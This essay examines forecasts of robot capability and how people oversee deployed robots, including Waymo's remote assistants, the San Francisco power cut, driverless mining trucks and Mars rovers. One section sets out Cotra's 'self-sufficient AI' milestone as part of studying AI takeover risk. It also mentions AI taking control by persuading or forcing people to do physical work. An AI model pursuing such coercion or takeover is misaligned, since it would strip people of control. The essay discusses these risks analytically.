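The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) describes an earlier survey in which AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of domestic work by 2033, averaged over 17 tasks. That date is still years away. Figure's robots finished 56% of their attempts at three chores in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that the forecast was not absurd, but no robot on sale does close to 39% of the housework.

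In January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who doubts that video can teach humanoids dexterity, published a list of dates before which he thought certain things would not happen. He grades the list publicly every New Year. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Figure's home trials came in September 2026, the first year he had allowed for, and covered less than he described. Forecasts like these are easier to get right than a median, because they are still correct if the event happens decades later.

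### What the industry expects

People who build robots give earlier dates. 何安 (2026), in *六位具身智能大佬同台*, reports on a July 2026 forum in Shanghai where six robotics specialists predicted when robots would have their "ChatGPT moment". Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said two years. Danfei Xu, a professor at Georgia Tech, said five, and speakers from Sunday Robotics, Tencent, Dyna Robotics and Physical Intelligence gave estimates in between.

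Only Yao explained the phrase. The robot would work out of the box, understand open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. Figure's 56% is not far below that, so two years is a credible forecast. But a robot could meet Yao's definition and still fail at one task in four, which few employers would accept from a person.

Yao also estimated that such a robot might need 100 million hours of training data, a thousand times as much manual work as Xiaomi recorded for its model. The 16,000 or so humanoids made worldwide in 2025 could record 99 million hours in a year if each worked 17 hours a day, but most of them have no useful work to do. Speakers at the forum agreed that the data would have to come largely from robots doing real jobs, but customers will not give robots those jobs until the robots can do them fairly well.

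Computing power is less of an obstacle. multipliercg's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects used about 1% as much computation in training as frontier models in other fields. Developers who find enough data can therefore train much larger models without waiting for better chips.

Most industry forecasts put factories well ahead of homes. In a report for IEEE, the engineers' association, 168 experts from 38 countries expected autonomous robots that work alongside people to be ready for commercial use in under two years, and factory humanoids with a sense of touch in two to five years (Huxiu, *IEEE《2030技术大趋势》*, 2026). Fortune's article on a Bank of America forecast (2026) dates humanoids that unload trucks to 2027 and household humanoids to the 2040s. It also quotes Elon Musk's warning that the spread of Tesla's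 humanoid will be "agonizingly slow", although he hopes to sell it to the public by the end of 2027.

The long gap between trucks and homes makes sense, because a warehouse is controlled and a home is not. The gap also means there may never be a single year in which machines catch up with humans. Candelon and Asséo (2026) argue in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that physical AI will spread task by task.

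### A world without people

The most demanding milestone that anyone has forecast a date for is self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed it in January 2026. AI would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the remaining AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

At first the machines would only have to stay switched on, so robots would have to maintain power stations, cables and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Eventually they would run short of some materials and have to invent substitutes. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

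The milestone matters to Cotra because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. An AI system that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She adds that AI could take control earlier by persuading or forcing some people to do the physical work.

Self-sufficiency is in one way a lower standard than matching humans. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation in an industry. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce something without people, however badly. They reach parity when removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and supremacy when the industry would do better without people. Farming has not even reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm.

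A self-sufficient AI population could rely on slow, clumsy and expensive robots, as long as they could adequately do every essential job from mining to chipmaking. Robots that matched people at most jobs would not be enough if there were still one essential job that no machine could do.

Cotra expects AI to match humans in software before it matches them in physical work. She thinks AI could be adequate at AI research within a couple of years, reach parity with humans a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including controlling robots, from far less data than current ones need. This would fit Erdil's view that the brain's advantage comes from better learning algorithms. Cotra thinks automation would then spread through the AI industry within a couple more years at most, because the industry readily adopts new technology,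 faces little consumer regulation and could buy suppliers that were slow to automate.

### Why Cotra says ten years and Lee says fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and self-driving cars, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a joint interview with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

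Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not very useful yet. Cotra mainly blames their AI, so better AI could quickly put thousands of existing robots to work. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. He doubts that their hands are anywhere near as good as human ones, and he contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days.

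There is good evidence for both views. Robots can do some delicate jobs without touch sensors, which suggests that better control can make up for poor hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. But greater intelligence doesn't stop gears from wearing out, and humanoid robot makers have published very little about how often their robots break down.

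Lee relies heavily on the history of simpler robots. Six years before the interview, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that the cost of repairs and human help left too little profit. Waymo's driverless cars also took much longer than people expected to get from handling 99% of situations correctly to 99.99%, and they still have to spread from city to city.

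This history is better evidence about whether robots are profitable than about whether they could keep themselves running without people. A delivery company will not buy a robot that costs more to repair than it earns. If people vanished, the remaining robots could be unprofitable as long as they repaired and replaced themselves faster than they wore out. Suppose a robot breaks down after 168 hours of work and another robot needs 20 hours to repair it, ten times as long as the technician in the earlier example. Robots would then spend about one hour on repairs for every eight hours of other work. They could sustain that heavy workload if they could also make the spare parts. However, people would have to build all those robots first, and companies will do that only if it is profitable.

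Lee also doubts that companies would want humanoids for most jobs. A simpler machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and more durable, and it can do most of a job if a person carries the parts to it. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest. Those people would be scattered across the world because they would have to work on site, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or under a floor. Lee therefore thinks that even an economy run by AI would need tens of millions of people for physical work, while Cotra can imagine it needing only thousands.

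Another dispute is about tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that AI companies have a strong reason to train systems on that knowledge before any disaster, because automating those workers would be profitable. She adds that more capable AI could rediscover what was missing by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 supports her a little, since it learned to use kitchen appliances from spoken coaching. But its coach already knew how to do the task, and far more can go wrong in a chip factory than with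 an air fryer.

Lee and Cotra come closer to agreement on incentives. Lee points out that replacing the staff of a chip factory would save some wages but might not make the factory run much faster. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and new factories abroad struggle to find trained staff. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that expansion is limited more by scarce expertise than by a lack of physical labour.

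Clara Collier, who interviewed them, raised a harder case with Cotra, the thousands of minor products that chips depend on. Nobody has much reason to train a special robot for each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, as general-purpose AI did for mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised software, but a single kind of AI later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. π0.7 shows an early sign of this in physical work because it can transfer what it learns between robots and tasks, but its success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks are still too low to keep a factory running.

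Finally, machines might match humans at physical work without being humanoid. Lee observes that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. The human hand, with its living, self-repairing cells, may be equally hard to copy in steel and plastic. Lee takes this as a reason to expect delay. Cotra thinks AI systems far more intelligent than people might shorten the wait by directing laboratory research and inventing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Nothing like this exists, so its probability is hard to estimate, but Cotra does not think anyone can safely call it very low.

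Most of the 40-year gap seems to come from two of these disagreements. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. His median forecast is 50 years, so he must expect to wait roughly 30 to 40 years for the prototype, or for machines to take over the last 1% of work. Cotra thinks AI will do much of the inventing and greatly shorten that wait. They disagree less about whether the software will be capable enough. Cotra recalled that Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, and Lee did not dispute this.

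### How fast could factories build robots?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026), who also graded robots' abilities for Epoch AI, asked how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would run the factories, and left out the effect of robots building robots.

They began with current production:

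| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Who buys them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Mostly researchers and marketers |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Users in inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | Mainly electronics and car makers |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly households, for vacuuming |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various users, with fast military growth |

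If these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because doubling production from a few hundred is easy and few of today's buyers want the robots for productive work. This was still largely true in November 2026, when Huxiu described commercial shows, education and research as the main uses for humanoids. Exceptions include Figure's robots at BMW and Tesla's Optimus, which according to Fortune works paid hours in Tesla's own factories.

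Denain and Rivière then looked at how much sudden demand had sped up production in the past. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it, so the annual growth factor rose 2.2 times. By the same measure, Soviet tank production sped up about 1.4 times. They used this range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out two extreme cases. American synthetic rubber production sped up more than fourfold from almost nothing, and production of small racing-style drones sped up only 1.2 times after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

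To apply the range to robots, one multiplies the yearly growth factor by it and converts the result, g, into a doubling time of 12 ln 2 / ln g months. Production of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3 times a year. If demand raised that to between 3.2 and 5.1 times a year, production would double every five to seven months. For humanoids, the researchers assumed that growth would slow to one doubling every nine months, that output would reach 200,000 a year, and that demand would surge at the end of 2027. Under these assumptions, factories would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

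Denain and Rivière also estimated directly whether manufacturers could find the factories and parts, because wartime growth rates don't show this. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, about 40,000 construction workers, and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. The world's car industry could manage these numbers. But the floor space estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' factory in Oregon can make 6,000 robots a year, and it was making only 150 to 500.

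The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. In the researchers' calculation, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not run short even at a hundred times current robot production. Reducers don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision that chips do, so factories can expand, and the researchers think output could rise 10 to 30 times under strong demand.

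Given these limits, they judged that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 was clearly achievable after such a surge, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands. Tesla's newest hands have about 50 actuators each. If other makers copied them, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, so the same supply would be enough for only a third as many robots. Makers therefore face a trade-off between better hands and more robots, at least for a few years.

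These estimates suggest that mass production could take slightly less time than the 10 to 20 years Lee gives. If output reached 7 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every two years, the total would pass 100 million around the start of 2036, eight years after the surge in demand. If it doubled every year, the total would pass that mark in 2034. Both calculations ignore robots that wear out, which is the problem that worries Lee. They also assume a robot that can already do most manual work. Denain and Rivière made the same assumption and did not forecast when such a robot would arrive.

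Even 10 million new humanoids would be a small workforce compared with the billions of people who do physical work. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does five-sixths as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift, so 10 million of them would replace about 8 million people. This is why Brooks expects a slow transformation even if the technology succeeds. He argues on his website that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, including electricity in homes and container shipping, each took over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

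### Which forecasting record applies?

Forecasters have recently been much too cautious about AI software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

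The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Experts surveyed by LEAP, the source of the 2034 coffee forecast, have also underestimated the pace of progress. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, they predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

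Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third of 421 people in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, but the contest tested predictions only one year ahead. Half of the contestants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and nobody can score that forecast yet.

Forecasts about machines in the physical world have more often been too early than too late. In 1991 Moravec thought that growth in computing power during that decade should make possible general-purpose robots with the physical skills of a reptile. Computing power grew roughly on schedule, but such robots did not appear in that time. People who had seen Waymo's and Starship's technology work assumed that it would soon be everywhere, and they were disappointed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one LEAP forecaster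 compares driverless technology to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because each city has its own regulations.

Sceptics have been wrong about robots too. The State of AI report predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The report may still be right that companies will struggle to find customers.

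Robot control is now largely a matter of training AI models, so the software record seems the better guide to when a robot will first do something. Progress within 2026 supports this. The best autonomous half-marathon time for a humanoid fell to less than a third of the previous year's winning time, and robot laundry work moved from the laboratory to a working business. The record of driverless cars is a better guide to how long it takes to make a robot dependable, cheap and common, because those steps involve wear, factories, customers and regulators, and a better model helps with them only indirectly.

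The date depends heavily on the pace of improvement, as a rough calculation shows. Figure's robots failed in 44% of their household attempts in September 2026. If making coffee is about equally hard, developers would need to halve the failure rate 3.7 times to reach 3.5%, the rate at which a robot would have a 90% chance of succeeding in three kitchens in a row. Halving it every year would get them there in the middle of 2030, and halving it every two years at the beginning of 2034. Nobody has measured the true pace, and the last few failures may be the hardest to eliminate, as they were for Waymo. Still, the LEAP experts' date requires only the slower pace, and given how often such panels have predicted AI advances too late, a date a few years earlier seems more likely.

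By the same reasoning, Cotra's and Lee's forecasts both look too confident. Cotra's forecast requires five things by 2036: capable software, durable robots, large numbers of them, automation of every essential supplier, and companies willing to deploy it all. If each had an independent 85% chance, the chance of all five would be 44%. They are not independent, since very capable AI would help with every one, but a single persistent obstacle would be enough to delay the milestone. Lee's figure of less than 10% within 20 years requires near-certainty that AI will not greatly speed up robot design. That is hard to defend when experts recently underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

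Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch over the next few years. Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories are making. Lee would also track the robots' cost and how easily people can repair them. He considers humanoids the crucial sign because a robot that can take over a person's whole job could eventually remove the need for people, whereas specialised machines still need someone to carry parts and fix breakdowns. Cotra would count any kind of automation in the chain that produces AI. She wants researchers to map that chain and work out how many people it still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions.

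## What do people still do where robots already work?

Many robots already do most of a job while people do the rest, an arrangement that Timothy B. Lee expects to last for decades. People may advise a driverless taxi from another continent, change the tyres on a mining truck or plan a Mars rover's next drive. The table sorts this work into the four jobs that people call oversight.

| Deployment | Remote control | Exceptions | Maintenance | Authority to stop |
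|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | Almost none | Remote assistants and roadside crews | Depot staff | The company and state regulators |
| Driverless mining trucks | None in normal work | Control room and crews in the pit | Mechanics on site | Control room and workers in the pit |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm | None | Warehouse workers | Technicians on site | Warehouse staff |
| Humanoids in homes | Maker's staff, for unfamiliar chores | Maker's staff and the owner | The maker | The owner |
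| Humanoids in factories | Little or none | Staff nearby | The maker's engineers | Factory staff |
| Mars rovers | None that is live | Engineers on Earth | Nobody | Engineers on Earth, after a delay |

### What Waymo's remote assistants do

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In February 2026, its more than 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles a week in six American cities. That month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies, from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and others, describe the job in unusual detail.

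A Waymo car sends a request to a human assistant when it meets something ambiguous. The simplest requests concern the cabin, such as whether anyone is still inside or whether it needs cleaning. Harder ones concern the road, and an assistant may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. Software sends each request to a free assistant with the right training, rather than having assistants watch particular cars. The assistant typically deals with the request in seconds and then returns to the pool.

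A Waymo car can reject an assistant's advice or wait before acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car also keeps working on the problem after asking for help and, according to Waymo's letter, resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

Companies differ over whether staff may move a vehicle remotely. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a car that has stopped in a fast lane beside the hard shoulder. The car creeps off the road at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. If everything else fails, Tesla's staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which saves sending someone out to fetch it. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, allows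 no remote driving. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry is supposed to reach a safe stop by itself, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

Signal delay is one reason to have remote staff advise cars rather than drive them. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds, and another 7 while the remote driver's command travels back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters little when a stationary car is waiting for advice about a road closure.

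### How many people stand behind the cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, or for fewer cars if some are parked. Waymo provides 400,000 paid trips a week, so each assistant on duty covers about 34 trips an hour, while a taxi driver might complete two or three.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's staffing figures put a rough upper limit on how often its cars get it. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without pause can give 8,400 answers an hour. The cars drive about 24,000 miles in that hour, so they would average almost three miles between answers. The true interval must be longer, because assistants take breaks and Waymo needs some spare capacity. A car that needs advice every five miles is much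 less independent than one that needs it every five hundred, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to Waymo's actual rate.

A more senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, the police, passengers and towing. When a Waymo car hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries.

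Most of the human work is probably done in person rather than remotely. Mechanics repair the cars, cleaners prepare them for passengers, electricians maintain the chargers, and guards watch the depots. Roadside crews fetch cars that cannot move. Waymo's letter says its remote assistants are few compared with these local workers, but does not say how many local workers there are. Anyone who counts only the remote staff will overestimate how much labour the cars save.

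### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

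The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and staying there would have been legal. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The car's ability to reject advice probably works best when its own sensor data conflicts with what the assistant says, as it did with the cyclist. It offers less protection when the car has requested help because it can't confidently identify what its sensors are detecting.

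In the report, Markey's office also objects to overseas assistants because of longer delays and foreign driving licences. The incident weakens that criticism, because this assistant was in the United States. Waymo had already announced a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 cars, after earlier cases of its cars passing school buses.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. As the power cut continued into the evening,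 requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in junctions.

Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting at least two minutes according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but appears to confuse cars with stoppages. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so many must have stopped more than once. The cars made roughly one of these long stops for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some stops may have had causes other than the dark signals.

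The city's emergency staff rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to its depots in stages. It told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that police, firefighters or other emergency workers had twice moved a car. Some stalled taxis also blocked other taxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that crews may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

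This was a common-cause failure. On an ordinary day, cars run into problems largely independently, so a small team can serve a large fleet. During the power cut, hundreds of cars met the same problem within hours. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That describes the backlog fairly, but the software also contributed, because it made cars send queries about junctions they could usually handle alone.

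Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they hesitate less at dark signals. It also says it can bring in more staff during a major incident, but it would not tell the city how many. The software change is probably more useful, because it leaves staff with fewer requests to answer when many cars are in difficulty at once. But it also removes a check, because an assistant may no longer be in a position to correct a car that misjudges a dark junction.

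### The freeway ban

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back while debris was cleared from the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless car edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the queue.

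On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, judging that they posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas that had them, out of its 13 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept serving ordinary streets and still tests on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, it must show the department that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

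Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the Route 101 closure involved no collisions or injuries. "Isolated" is hard to accept, because the company had already paused freeway trips in May and in June reported more than a dozen earlier cases of cars entering closed work zones. The same thing happened again after it resumed the trips later in the year.

Neither of Potter's accounts mentions a request for help. If a car classifies a closed lane as open, that error would not trigger a request. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would have helped here only if they were also watching cars that had not requested help. Police officers corrected one car on the spot, and a regulator with the authority to stop the service dealt with the wider problem.

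### Set against the crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo raised the human figure in this comparison to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also supports Waymo, finding 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. IIHS is an independent research institute funded by American insurers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million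 driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out. Crash rates also don't count a delayed ambulance or an illegally passed school bus. The figures come from cars supported by remote assistants, mechanics and roadside crews, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without that help.

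### Driverless mining trucks

Mines solved many of these problems by controlling the road. Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into regular service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and several companies now run large fleets of them. The trucks carry hundreds of tonnes of rock at a time from the digging machines to the crusher or waste heap. Their routes have no pedestrians, cyclists or school buses. Each truck follows a mapped lane by satellite positioning, and the other vehicles carry transmitters so the control system can track them.

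Rio Tinto supervises its iron-ore trucks in north-western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The controllers assign trucks to jobs, close roads and respond when a truck stops, but they don't steer. A truck stops for anything it detects in its lane, whether a boulder or a harmless clump of weeds, and somebody in the pit may have to drive over, look and clear the way. The wait costs money, especially if other trucks queue behind, but it doesn't delay an ambulance, as a stopped vehicle on a public road might. Workers who enter the driverless zone can also carry a radio device that stops all nearby trucks, so they don't have to go through the control room if they see danger.

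Driverless trucks leave a lot of work for people on the site. Operators still drive many of the digging machines, and others run the graders and water carts that smooth the roads and keep dust down. Mechanics refuel and service the trucks and change their tyres. Automation may even give the mechanics more to do, because running the trucks for more hours puts more wear on the engines, brakes and tyres. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, since it did not stop for meals or shift changes.

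### A warehouse arm with a person nearby

The goods that Amazon's Vulcan arm handles vary much more than a mine's loads, but a person can easily take over from the arm. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025, it said the arm could handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses. Amazon gave it the highest and lowest bins, which people can reach only by climbing a ladder or bending down, and left much of the rest to its employees.

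This division keeps most of the difficult items away from the robot. A camera also checks that the arm has taken only the right item on each pick. When Vulcan calls for a worker, the item can wait in its bin, so nobody has to respond within seconds, and the worker can pick it by hand instead of guiding the robot. The arm can therefore be useful long before it can handle every item, as long as the warehouse employs people who can pick the rest.

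### Humanoids at home and in factories

Homes vary at least as much as warehouses but may have no trained worker nearby. The robot maker 1X started taking orders for its $20,000 household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025. For chores that Neo did not know, the company planned to let owners book a session in which one of its employees would control the robot through a headset. The employee would see through the robot's cameras, so owners could put certain rooms off limits and have the software blur people.

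Teleoperation makes the robot more useful immediately, and each session produces a recording that 1X can use for training. But it saves hardly any labour, and a chore can take longer than it would by hand. In a Wall Street Journal test, Neo took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher with a person controlling it. The expense might be worthwhile if each session teaches the robot a chore that it can then do alone in thousands of homes, but if every home needs its own sessions, 1X will still depend on people to do the chores remotely, slowly and at high cost.

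In factories and warehouses, employers can give a humanoid one job and arrange the area around it. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia by late 2025, while people stayed out of its work area. Figure aimed for a shift without interventions at BMW, which implies that somebody was available to intervene. At the laundry where Physical Intelligence's model ran autonomously 92% of the time, the remaining 8% would be about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One attendant could perhaps look after several such robots, but only if they did not all need help at once.

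Stopping a humanoid is also harder than stopping an arm on a fixed base. If someone cuts the power to a two-legged robot, it falls over and may hit that person. Until makers can get humanoids to sit or crouch reliably in an emergency, employers have good reason to keep people at a distance, which means workers take longer to reach a robot that needs help.

### Working on Mars

People can't steer a machine on Mars in real time or reach it. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are. If a rover were about to drive off a ledge, engineers on Earth would find out too late to stop it.

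The team for NASA's Perseverance rover plans the rover's work in advance. They study the latest pictures, choose where it should go and what it should examine, check the commands and send them in a batch. The rover then works alone, often for a whole Martian day. As it drives, its navigation software builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead from camera images and picks a route around rocks. Verma, Maimone and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that the rover used this software for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year.

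If the rover detects a fault it cannot handle, it stops most activities and waits for instructions. The team may lose a day of research, but the stopped rover blocks no traffic, and its nuclear power source keeps it warm. The engineers can therefore spend days or weeks on a problem that a Waymo assistant would have to settle in seconds.

Nobody can replace a part on Mars, so engineers look for ways to work around the damage. In late 2016 the mechanism that pushed the drill forward on NASA's older rover, Curiosity, stopped working reliably. Engineers experimented with a duplicate rover on Earth and found that Curiosity could push the drill with its whole arm instead. It was drilling rock again in 2018. Curiosity compensated for the damage, as a robot does when it learns to limp, but people had to work out how, which took them more than a year.

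The helicopter Ingenuity also followed plans from Earth, but it kept itself stable and on course by tracking features on the ground with a camera. NASA had planned up to five flights, and Ingenuity made 72 in less than three years. The last, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team locate the helicopter after its previous flight had ended early. The team lost contact with it during the descent.

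NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published the most likely explanation that December. Ingenuity was flying over sand ripples with few features for its camera to track, so it miscalculated its speed and was moving sideways when it landed. The impact on the sloping sand tilted it sharply, and the strain snapped the tips of all four rotor blades. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that a whole blade came off. The helicopter re-established contact the next day, and most of its electronics still worked. A technician could have fitted new blades on Earth, but nobody could repair it on Mars, so it never flew again.

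### Why some robots need more help than others

How often a robot needs help depends heavily on how much its surroundings vary. Mines limit that variation with fences and mapped roads, and Amazon limits it by choosing which goods reach the robot arm. Little of this is possible in a home, so 1X planned for full remote control. A normally predictable place can also suddenly become less predictable, as San Francisco did when the traffic lights went out.

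How quickly people must respond to a robot depends on how much disruption a delay causes. Mars is far less familiar than a San Francisco junction, but a rover can stand still there overnight, while a driverless taxi stopped in a junction becomes an obstacle within minutes. A company can keep more people on call, or it can make delays less disruptive, for instance by programming cars to leave the junction before they request help. Stopping robots somewhere safe is therefore very valuable to anyone who runs a large fleet.

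Neither of these matters much if the robot fails to detect its own mistake. Ingenuity could not detect that its speed estimate was wrong, and the cars on Route 101 apparently did not detect the closure. In San Francisco the cars made the opposite error and requested help at junctions they could usually cross unaided. Engineers can adjust how uncertain a car must be before it requests help, but this only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires the car to get better at judging when it is wrong, which is a separate skill from driving well.

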